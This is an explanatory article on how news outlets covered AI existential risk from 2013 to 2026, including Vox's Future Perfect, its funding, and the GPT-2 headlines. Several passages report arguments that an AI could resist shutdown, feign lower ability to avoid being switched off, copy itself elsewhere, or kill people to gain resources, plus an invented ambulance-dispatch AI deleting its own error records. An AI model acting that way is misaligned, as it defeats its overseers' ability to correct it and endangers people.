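# News coverage of advanced AI and existential risk since 2018, and its effect on public expectations

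## Existential risk, news framing and the press before 2018

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that an advanced AI system could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a lecture on the subject, Yorick Wilks (2019) traced the worry to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that even if people could switch thinking machines off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". For decades afterwards, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and the work of a small circle of academics. General-interest outlets (newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and news sites that write for the broad public rather than a trade or specialist audience) took it up in bursts from 2013 and more steadily from about 2018. By September 2026 it had become a lead story on network television news. It takes different kinds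 of evidence to show what these outlets published, what the public came to believe, and whether the coverage caused those beliefs.

### The claim and its critics

People who take the risk seriously argue that a superintelligence could threaten humanity through its power and its goals, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be better than people at reaching its goals, and even a small lead might be enough. *Omens*, a 2013 essay by Ross Andersen in the online magazine Aeon, quoted Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who pointed out that a tiny difference in intelligence separates seven billion humans from the endangered chimpanzee. Intelligence also does not guarantee good goals. Armstrong's colleague Daniel Dewey told Andersen that "the strong realisation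 of most motivations is incompatible with human existence", because large projects use up matter that people need, and an AI might disregard people as builders disregard ants. Even goals that sound kind can fail, since a machine that maximised happiness might keep everyone on heroin. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gave a reason to doubt that people could correct such an error in time, which is that an AI, unlike a car, could design better versions of itself in a loop.

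Critics have rejected nearly every step of this argument. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 2014 that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", a claim that *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) disputes. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, expected progress in small steps, with time to see trouble coming. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Pinker's point that intelligence brings no desires of its own is also a premise of the argument for the risk, and Torres replied that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target. The two camps disagree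 mainly over whether engineers can specify goals well enough, and catch mistakes early enough, in a system more capable than they are. Ng's objection, which has aged worst, relied on the limits of AI at the time, when it could barely guide a robot to open a door (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*).

### Agenda-setting and framing

Arguments about machines that nobody has built give daily news little to report. They suit explanatory journalism, which sets out the background and arguments of an issue instead of the day's events. Vox's donor-funded section Future Perfect began covering the subject this way in 2018. Communication researchers have two main ideas about how news and explanatory stories might affect readers.

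Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage of an issue has on how important people think the issue is. Researchers call this perceived importance salience and distinguish it from belief, since someone can rank AI high among national problems without holding any view on extinction. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on. They also coded the political news in nine outlets that served the town. The weight the outlets gave to the main issues correlated at +0.967 with the weight voters gave them. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly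 successful in telling its readers what to think about". The correlation rests on only 100 people in one town and a short list of issues, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove the effect.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and US support for the other side as the remedy. Entman also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as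 saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as letting 400 people die.

In news the choice of frame bears on blame as well. Take an invented event. An AI system that dispatches ambulances for a hospital group deletes the records of its own errors. The group had skipped an outside safety test, and the developer plans to release a stronger version within months. Two editors could write, with equal accuracy:

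- "AI hid its mistakes from doctors, and a stronger version is coming"
- "Hospital group skipped safety test before handing ambulances to AI"

The headline about hidden mistakes suggests that the cause lies in the machine and that the remedy is to hold back the stronger version. The headline about the skipped test suggests that managers were careless, which brings to mind inspections and lawsuits. If the story about hidden mistakes also discussed whether humans could keep control of such systems at all, it would have an extinction frame, which presents AI chiefly as a possible threat to human survival. The story about the skipped test has a present-harms frame, which emphasizes damage already occurring, such as bias, surveillance, misinformation and job loss. Entman cautioned, however, that a frame may not influence readers, because they interpret a text through the beliefs they already hold.

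### Coverage, opinion and cause

Researchers can therefore measure the volume of coverage, its frames, and its effect on readers. To measure volume and frames, they use content analysis, in which people or software systematically code a sample of texts. Several teams have applied it to newspaper stories about AI. To measure effects, researchers often use survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen respondents different texts so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Such work is scarce. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12.4 percent used survey experiments and 3.2 percent analysed news. They were surprised to find almost no empirical work on attitudes to artificial general intelligence, the broadly capable kind of AI that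 the extinction argument is about.

An ordinary survey cannot establish cause. If stories about AI extinction double in a year while the share of adults who fear it rises by ten percentage points, the stories may have frightened people, or editors may have commissioned more of them after noticing that readers were already frightened. A startling new product may also have caused both increases.

McCombs and Shaw argued that few voters ever saw a candidate in person, so nearly everything people knew about the campaign must have come from the news. That argument works poorly for AI, because the public has other sources. People use AI systems themselves and draw their own conclusions. Many have also seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films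 such as *The Terminator*, and another survey in which 58 percent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. AI companies also speak to the public directly, through product launches and their executives' posts. Journalists then report those statements, so a reader can encounter the same warning both directly from a company and in the news, and credit either source.

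A few researchers have run randomised experiments with real news outlets. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, on dates the researchers chose at random. Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 63 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with the German news site Focus Online on four experiments with more than 15,000 participants in all, covering crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether participants read true or false news had a large effect on what they knew, but close to zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least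 in the short term.

News coverage may sway opinion about AI extinction more than opinion about crime or the economy. Fewer readers had a settled opinion about it, and years of stories could change views that a single article cannot. Still, the German result is a good reason to want direct evidence before crediting the press with a change in public opinion.

### A philosopher and two celebrities

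Before 2018 the claim reached the general public largely through three men. One was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Andersen spent a week with him for *Omens*, which discusses fossils, asteroids and supervolcanoes before turning to AI. Other sites shared the essay under more dramatic titles, including Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* and Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, on the science-fiction site io9. The io9 item took a minute to read, but its one long quotation was Andersen's warning against imagining an AI as a very clever person. Some readers were unconvinced. In a 2013 discussion of the essay on the forum MetaFilter, *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?*, one commenter dismissed the AI part as a "tired SF cliche masquerading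 as deep philosophical insight".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and became a New York Times best-seller, which is unusual for a dense work of analytic philosophy. The Financial Times reviewer, quoted in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Financial Times Reviews Superintelligence* (2014), saw "no doubting the force" of its arguments. Searle's hostile review appeared in the New York Review of Books that October. By the time Khatchadourian profiled Bostrom for the New Yorker in November 2015, admirers were comparing the book to *Silent Spring*, and Bill Gates had recommended it. Khatchadourian also reported that many prominent AI researchers called Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, and that the technologist Jaron Lanier said the whole conversation was really about religion. Khatchadourian wrote that both sides had been caricatured because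 the argument ran on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals, with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it.

Far more people probably met the idea through a quotation. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, answered questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recorded his guess that AI was "our biggest existential threat". He also compared building it to summoning a demon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* explained that this was news because "the world listens" when a technological pioneer of such standing worries.

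Five weeks later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He too was answering a question, in his case about new software that helped him communicate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* included a dissenter, the chatbot designer Rollo Carpenter, who believed that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". It also reported Hawking's reasoning that full AI would redesign itself ever faster while humans evolved slowly. It left out the problem of goals, which was central to Bostrom's case, so readers got only half of the reason for Hawking's fear.

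In July 2017 Musk repeated the warning to a meeting of US state governors. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked, grinning, whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk replied that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as GBH (2017) reported. Musk also asked for government oversight, as he had in 2014. By August, Fortune (2017) was covering the speech partly as a quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook.

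These warnings were memorable exceptions in the press of the 2010s, which was mostly hopeful about AI. Kelley and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times articles in which coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. The New Left Review did later write that public debate about humanity's self-destruction turned increasingly towards AI after *Superintelligence*.

### The Terminator as illustration

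The exceptions tended to depict the risk as killer robots. When the news agency AFP (2014) wrote up Hawking's interview, it likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films, which the BBC's own report had not mentioned, and newspapers that ran AFP's story printed the comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, wrote in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that articles about Hawking's warning typically came with "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", and that many AI researchers rolled their eyes at such articles.

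In Entman's terms, the picture is a complete frame, with a problem (armed robots), a cause (hatred of humans) and an obvious remedy (to stop building mechanical soldiers). Bostrom had asked Andersen to think of AI as something like a hurricane, "strong, but indifferent". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that film stereotypes were spoiling the argument in both directions, with the public mistaking AI researchers for mad scientists and the researchers mistaking Bostrom and Hawking for naive technophobes.

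Journalists shared responsibility for the confusion with the people they covered. The Nevada Independent quoted Musk telling the governors' meeting that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street and killing people". A month later, Musk and more than a hundred other technology executives published an open letter against autonomous weapons, and EUobserver guessed that photo editors everywhere "must have had a field day". Pictures of killer robots were at least relevant to that letter. But weapons that people build on purpose are a different problem from a system that escapes control, and readers who saw the same metal skull above both stories had little help in telling them apart.

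The use of Terminator pictures in AI coverage continued into the 2020s. In *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*, published by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2022, the researcher Teemu Roos said he warned every interviewer not to use a Terminator picture if they wanted a second interview.

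## Vox's Future Perfect, 2018–2026

In the 2010s, the risk of human extinction from AI usually became news when a famous person expressed concern about it. On 15 October 2018 Vox, an American news site that specialises in explanatory journalism, opened Future Perfect, a section that could cover the subject at any time. Its outlook came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. AI was one of the section's many subjects. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) mentions three launch-day stories: an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty, and a piece on epidemics by Barack Obama's "Ebola czar".

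### Founding and funding

The idea for Future Perfect came out of a running argument at the Washington Post between Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, who later co-founded Vox. Kelsey Piper, who had been one of the section's writers for a year, recounted the argument in *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave at an effective altruism conference in October 2019. When the two men covered Senate procedure together, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important they would "never write about anything but malaria". In *One year of Future Perfect*, Matthews (2019) gave the final form of the question as what they would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, especially those that other outlets neglected.

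The Rockefeller Foundation funded the section with a grant of $380,000 over 14 months. Its spokesperson told Nieman Lab that ending poverty would take big ideas and wealthy backers, and that exploring the social impact of such efforts was in the public interest. The grant allowed Matthews to move from politics to the new section full time and paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager. Matthews led the section with the policy editor Elbert Ventura, and the other writers at the launch were Piper and Abby Higgins. Piper had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student and had then headed the writing team at the company Triplebyte. By February 2019 only she and Matthews were writing for the section, and Sigal Samuel was about to join them from the Atlantic. Wiblin and Harris (2019) recorded Piper's routine at that time in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have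 room to write about important things*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. On most days she sent her editor about three story ideas, started work on the one or two he liked, and revised the previous day's article.

The grant also made Future Perfect less dependent on page views. Many departments at Vox had page-view targets, but Piper said that Future Perfect did not need a certain number of views to keep existing, although views were "still pretty important". When an interviewer asked her on stage what would have happened without grants, she said she thought Vox would have kept the writers but moved them towards subjects that drew readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. Donors therefore did less to sustain AI coverage than one might expect, since by 2019 it might have survived on advertising. They did pay for a writer who already cared about AI, and they protected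 less popular subjects such as global health.

Rockefeller did not renew the grant. According to Piper, the foundation was not very unhappy with the section, which was a departure from its normal work. The *Future Perfect* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists the later donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–21 and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. By August 2022 the section had nine staff.

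*One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (Tolan, 2024), a CNN investigation of political donations, reported that McClave and his wife, Emily Berger, who both worked at the trading firm Jane Street, were BEMC's officers. The foundation had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million, more than six times the Rockefeller grant. McClave had also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, so he had a financial interest in AI while helping to run a foundation that funded coverage of it. Tolan reported no interference with the journalism. It is hard to say whether such a donor would gain from stories about dangerous AI, which might help a company that advertises its caution or might bring regulation that costs it money.

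Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, paid for reporting on its own field. Its money sometimes came from other funders. According to a funding note in Vox's *Humanity is failing one of its greatest moral tests*, an article on factory farming, Animal Charity Evaluators supported the series and had received a grant from Builders Initiative.

Future Perfect's most awkward donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's best-known backers. In 2022 his family foundation gave Vox Media $200,000 for a Future Perfect project on "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress", a subject much wider than AI. FTX collapsed that November, and prosecutors charged him with fraud in December. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* quoted a Vox Media spokesperson as saying that $14,000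 had been "suspended" before the news broke and that the company had put the project on hold. "Suspended" was probably a mistake for "spent", which is the word CoinGape's *Media organizations to return grants by SBF* uses, because the spokesperson also promised "the balance", which would be $186,000, to a restitution fund. The promise depended on somebody creating such a fund, and at the end of December The Fine Print's *Sam Bankman-Fried's media money* (2022) still described Vox as looking for somewhere to return the money.

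### "The case for taking AI seriously"

Piper first approached the subject through Elon Musk, the best-known person worried about it. In *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, published on 2 November, Piper (2018) told readers that the risk "isn't just a weird worry of Elon Musk". *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018), published on 21 December, made the argument in full. It answered nine questions a newcomer might ask, from what AI is to how worried to be. The format suited Vox's rule that a smart reader with no background should be able to follow every article. It also let Piper present the obvious objections, such as switching the computer off, as the reader's own questions and answer them one at a time.

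*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* opens with two quotations that had spread the claim in 2014, Stephen Hawking's on the end of the human race and Musk's on the biggest existential threat. Piper imagines the reader's response ("Wait, what?") and replies that the worry is "rooted in research". After that, she mostly cites researchers. She mentions Musk again only as a founder of OpenAI, and Hawking only for a comparison between humanity and an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project.

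Piper's argument started with AI that already existed. A program that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from a biased justice system and becomes biased itself. A program told to get a high score in a video game may hack the scoring instead of playing well. Rosie Campbell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these were small versions of the large problem, the gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want. Piper thus used present harms as evidence for the extinction argument, while later critics treated the two subjects as rivals for attention.

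She then argued that a machine as capable as a person was possible. She conceded that AI could not find its way through an unfamiliar building to a particular desk, or read a book and retain its concepts. But she said that a shortage of computing power had held back much of the field, and that the cost of computing was falling roughly tenfold every ten years. Methods that had seemed useless had begun to work once researchers could run them on bigger machines. She added that the loop of self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965, could start with an AI that was worse than people at everything except building AI.

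Piper's central argument answers the third question, how AI could "wipe us out". Piper asks readers to imagine a system whose goal is to estimate some number with high confidence. More computers would make it more confident, so it could kill everyone with a biological weapon, without any malice, to free all the computers in the world.

To show that real programs pursue the wrong goal, Piper drew on examples collected by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Google's sister company. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and measured how far their feet rose from the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. This is called specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers asked for but not what they meant. To explain why such behavior could become dangerous, Piper relied on a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that nearly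 any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, improve itself and resist being switched off, because these help it achieve the goal. By this reasoning, a chess program that found a way to get more computing power, or to stop someone unplugging it mid-game, would use it because doing so would help it win.

The article is weakest where it connects Krakovna's examples to Omohundro's argument. Piper writes that AI systems "already do that" in the form of "weird glitches in games". A creature that grows into a pole has exploited a bad measurement, but it has no plan to preserve itself and no idea that anyone might turn it off. The examples are good evidence that designers fail to specify what they want, but in 2018 the claim that AI systems would seek survival and resources still rested on Omohundro's reasoning.

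Piper applied the same reasoning to the off switch. An AI that expected people to shut it down if it made them nervous would avoid making them nervous, perhaps by pretending to be less able than it was. With internet access, it could also copy itself elsewhere. Piper agreed that keeping such systems offline would be wise but thought it would not happen, because many companies and governments were building AI and the least cautious would set the level of safety for everyone.

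She traces the worry from Alan Turing through Good to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her most striking example is Good, who wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine early. In unpublished notes from shortly before his death in 2009, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Most of the quotations come from papers, books and opinion pieces, so a doubtful reader could look them up.

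The sceptics got less space but appeared throughout. Some thought advanced AI too distant to plan for. Others feared that hype would end in disappointment and ruin the field, pointing to AI's need for large amounts of data and to self-driving cars that remained mediocre after billions of dollars of spending. Piper cited both an opinion piece by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, and the reply by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe. She then suggested that the two sides were closer than they looked, because even Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wanted people to study the risk even if it was "very unlikely and very far in the future". But a person can favour a little research on almost any remote danger, so LeCun's support for it did not resolve the main dispute over whether extinction was plausible at all.

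Piper wrote that most experts in AI considered it a much larger extinction risk than climate change, which was more than her evidence showed. Her reason was that analysts of existential risk do not expect climate change to kill everyone. Those analysts are a different group from AI experts, and their views on climate change do not show what most AI researchers thought about AI. Elsewhere she acknowledged that there was no consensus. She also cited an estimate that around 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and concluded that whether or not humanity should be afraid, it should be "doing our homework".

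Ross Andersen in Aeon and Raffi Khatchadourian in the New Yorker had explained Bostrom's ideas to general readers years earlier, at greater length and with more attention to Bostrom himself. Anyone who had heard that serious people feared AI and wanted to know why could read Piper's article, which wasn't built around a person or an event. Some readers told her they now had a clear explanation to show others.

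### Readers, donations and recruits

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Piper said that very few complicated ideas stick after a single 2,000-word article, though it might interest someone enough to read another. She hoped to change what counted as normal. A young researcher who decided to work on AI safety might hear from friends that this seemed important, or that it was a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She thought broad, friendly familiarity with the subject would make the first response more likely, but admitted that this was very hard to quantify.

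In her 2019 talk, Piper estimated that about 10,000 people reliably read nearly everything the section published. She also said that effective altruists were a huge part of the audience, so some of those readers presumably already knew the case for AI risk. An article on the backlash against plant-based meat, she said, had reached 2.5 million viewers in a few days. Vox could evidently bring a Future Perfect story to people far outside effective altruism, but that story was about food, and the count includes viewers who left after the headline.

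She gave no number for AI but said that it did "pretty well", meaning better than global health and development, whose articles seldom reached people beyond the regular readers. Her remark is useful because she could see the traffic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's popularity. It does not help estimate how many people read or believed the December 2018 article.

The closest thing to a measure of Future Perfect's effect is a donation figure from GiveWell, which recommends charities based on its research and asks people who donate through its site what prompted them. Donors who named Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. Piper thought this underestimated Vox's influence, since many donors skip the question or give directly to the charities. She also recognized that Future Perfect could not take credit for all of it. The section opened in October, just before the months when most people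 donate, and Matthews had been writing about effective giving at Vox for years. Some of those donors would surely have given without reading Vox. Even so, the figure shows that some readers acted on what they read, at least when the article named a charity and the action took a few minutes, whereas an article about AI extinction offers most readers nothing so simple to do.

Piper also hoped that in five years she might meet people at effective altruism conferences who had come because of Future Perfect. The early evidence, from the movement's annual survey, was discouraging. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* reported where 2,137 members had first heard of effective altruism. Fewer than 1 percent (at most 21 people) chose Future Perfect, against 14 percent for personal contacts. Five of them added a comment. Two mentioned articles by Matthews, one mentioned articles on the Ice Bucket Challenge, one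 mentioned Piper's personal blog, and one just named Future Perfect. Moss wrote that routes that might be called mass outreach, such as Future Perfect, had brought in "almost no people".

The section was still very new in 2019, but the next surveys showed no sign of a surge. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the smaller sources had each changed by less than one percentage point. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss listed the New York Times, the BBC, the Guardian and the Atlantic among the news outlets where members had first heard of the movement, but did not mention Vox. Piper's old blog, The Unit of Caring, was among the three blogs that members named most often.

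These surveys cover people who joined effective altruism and then answered a long questionnaire. They leave out readers who decided after reading Piper's article that AI risk was a reasonable worry but did not join the movement. The surveys suggest that Future Perfect did not recruit many activists, but Piper's hope about friends and families remains untested.

Piper was also unsure that publicity would help. In the talk she described two stories about AI. In the simple one, technology companies are "probably going to do something stupid", and government should regulate them first. In the complicated one, any company, government or nonprofit that builds advanced AI will face technical problems so hard that the result may be bad even under cautious rules. She worried that coverage might spread the simple story to people who would later need to understand the complicated one, and that by then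 the movement would have used up public approval and got in the way. In Robert Entman's terms, the two stories are different frames, with different causes and remedies. Her article devoted four of its nine questions to the technical problem before turning to politics, but a reader who remembers only that Vox called AI a threat could easily fill in the simple story from experience with Facebook.

### The charge of advocacy

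The main criticism of Future Perfect is that it promotes a movement to which its writers belong, and much of the evidence for this comes from the writers themselves. In her talk, Piper said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists and worked on Future Perfect because they thought it could do a lot of good. She found many of her stories on the Effective Altruism Forum. She invited the audience to email her if an article seemed likely to cause problems, and said she wanted to be in tune with the community's opinions on where publicity could backfire.

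The effective altruism movement found the AI article useful. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* became part of the EA Handbook, a set of readings for newcomers to the movement, in November 2020. Open Philanthropy, a foundation and large funder of AI safety work, included it in *In the News*, a selection of coverage of its own and its grantees' work.

Vox replies that editors, not donors, make the decisions. The ethics statement on Piper's Vox author page, *Kelsey Piper*, allowed writers to cover organisations they had donated to if they disclosed it, and kept editorial decisions separate from fundraising. In its general ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) adds that it will never remove an article at a funder's direction. Piper told the conference that Future Perfect was "not an EA project" and that if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts, the section would cover it in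 detail. She also said the section would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, so that readers, and possibly the writers themselves, would feel that it was free to express its views.

Piper's AI article followed the disclosure rule. Under the sixth question, she told readers that she had donated to MIRI in 2017 and 2018. But the disclosure came two questions after she had introduced MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, as one of the people who had reached the same conclusion as Bostrom.

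Rules of this kind stop a donor from dictating a story but do little about the choice of subject, where a shared outlook matters most. Piper compared Future Perfect to sports journalism, saying that the section assumed its readers cared about the most important questions in the world, just as sports journalists assume their readers care about sport. But people agree on what sport is, whereas critics such as Etzioni disputed that human extinction from AI was among the most important questions. The section's staff thought it was, so they had taken a side in that dispute before they began to write.

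The Nation (2025) made a similar complaint about The Argument, a new magazine that had hired Piper. It named the magazine's wealthy backers and summed up the company as "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them". Applied to Future Perfect, the complaint is that rich people with certain beliefs pay writers who already share them, which can happen even if nobody gives orders and everyone involved is sincere.

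The fair criticism of Future Perfect is that it gave one side's priorities a permanent desk at a major outlet. But it did report failures in the field it admired. Matthews's list of the section's best work in its first year included Piper's reporting on the closure of No Lean Season, a charity programme against seasonal poverty. This may be the story that Open Philanthropy listed for June 2019 under the headline "This charity just canceled one of its poverty programs. That's a good thing.", in which case the coverage was sympathetic. Most of what Piper wrote about AI in 2018 was also accurate and made the main doubts clear.

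### Departures, 2025–2026

By the summer of 2026, both of the section's main writers from its first winter had left. Piper joined The Argument at its launch in August 2025, as Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* reported. The magazine, which campaigns for liberal values, had raised $4 million, and The Nation listed Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among its backers. The Argument's *The Team* lists Piper as a staff writer on AI, technology, science and politics. In 2019 she had hoped to see something like Future Perfect at outlets with different politics from Vox's, but The Argument's politics were not very different.

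Matthews went to work for Open Philanthropy, a move Roush (2025) announced that October in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director, followed him there in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer, according to *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026). Walsh had covered AI for Future Perfect and written *End Times* (2019), a book on existential risks including AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

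Two of the section's senior journalists had thus moved to the funder whose money Piper had thought the section should probably refuse. The moves make it harder to describe the section as separate from the movement. They are poor evidence that either man slanted earlier stories to please a future employer, since people change jobs for many reasons and journalism offers fewer jobs each year.

Future Perfect was still running when Walsh left, and Roush described its subject as the "policies, people, and forces" that could make the future better for everyone. It was no longer the only donor-backed source of AI journalism, since the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit, was paying for AI reporting at other outlets. Vox's parent company had also signed an agreement with OpenAI.

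## GPT-2, GPT-3 and LaMDA in the news, 2019–2022

In her December 2018 article, Piper asked readers to imagine a dangerous AI system. Two months later, general-interest outlets had a real program to write about. It was a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Three stories about language models reached a wide public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Journalists brought human extinction into all three, although none began as a claim about it.

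### GPT-2 and the "too dangerous" headlines

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, announced its model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model had been trained on eight million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent news story that quoted an invented biologist. The paper also described the model's failures, such as writing about fires burning under water, and said that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half the samples were reasonable.

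OpenAI normally shared its models, but it withheld the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released one with 117 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. These are all harms that people would cause deliberately, whereas the extinction argument concerns a system that pursues goals its makers never intended. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and did not describe GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. It wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and admitted that other researchers could build the same thing.

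The next day Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, told readers of the Independent about the fake news and impersonation that worried OpenAI. The story was accurate except for the phrase "too dangerous to release", which both the headline and the first sentence attributed to OpenAI. Lee (2019), in *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* for the BBC, also described the fear of fake news correctly, but the headline moved the word "malicious" from the people who might misuse the program to the program itself. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* made the connection to extinction. It reminded readers of the 2014 warning by Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, and added that OpenAI's researchers seemed to share his concerns.

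The headlines had some basis. A company that withholds a program because of "malicious applications" is saying it could do harm. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before. But the phrase "too dangerous to release" left out both OpenAI's doubts and the nature of the danger.

OpenAI's staff were also thinking about much more capable systems. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, some of them at OpenAI. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, the person said, and if researchers did not start changing how they published, they would not be ready when it really mattered. The same person had seen a Google post that mentioned generating long, realistic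 articles, and concluded that OpenAI should speak first: "We should try and frame this." GPT-2 was thus a rehearsal for the release of more dangerous models, which was difficult to convey in a headline.

Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised the complaint from academics who work on language that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to get media attention. Yann LeCun of Facebook joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web, a technology news site, described how OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time, a common practice that explains why so many stories appeared at once. The site blamed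 OpenAI for putting two stories into one email, one about a particular model and one about the ethics of releasing models in general. It also blamed reporters, whose articles were often careful but ran under careless headlines.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected more specifically that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model without giving academics the same access, and had explained the risks only in a list of bullet points. Nobody outside OpenAI could judge how frightening the model was, yet one outlet was already telling readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also rejected the comparison with computer security, where researchers keep a flaw quiet until the manufacturer can fix it, because no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news.

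Shevlane's interviews support part of the charge, showing that OpenAI wanted attention and tried to shape the story. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI also wanted money. Critics were suspicious because it was raising capital in 2019 as it moved away from being a nonprofit. The staff who told Shevlane they were concerned about publication habits had every reason to prefer that explanation. OpenAI could easily have had both motives.

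Some outsiders thought that OpenAI was right about the danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* warned that one person could use such a model to fake widespread public support by producing endless comments that all looked different. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described trying a version half the size of the full model. She typed in the false statement that vaccines cause autism and got back a confident passage with links to two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects. She had to run the program several times to get the passage, and it contradicted itself. Mitchell called the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought", but wrote that she "began to understand why OpenAI hesitated".

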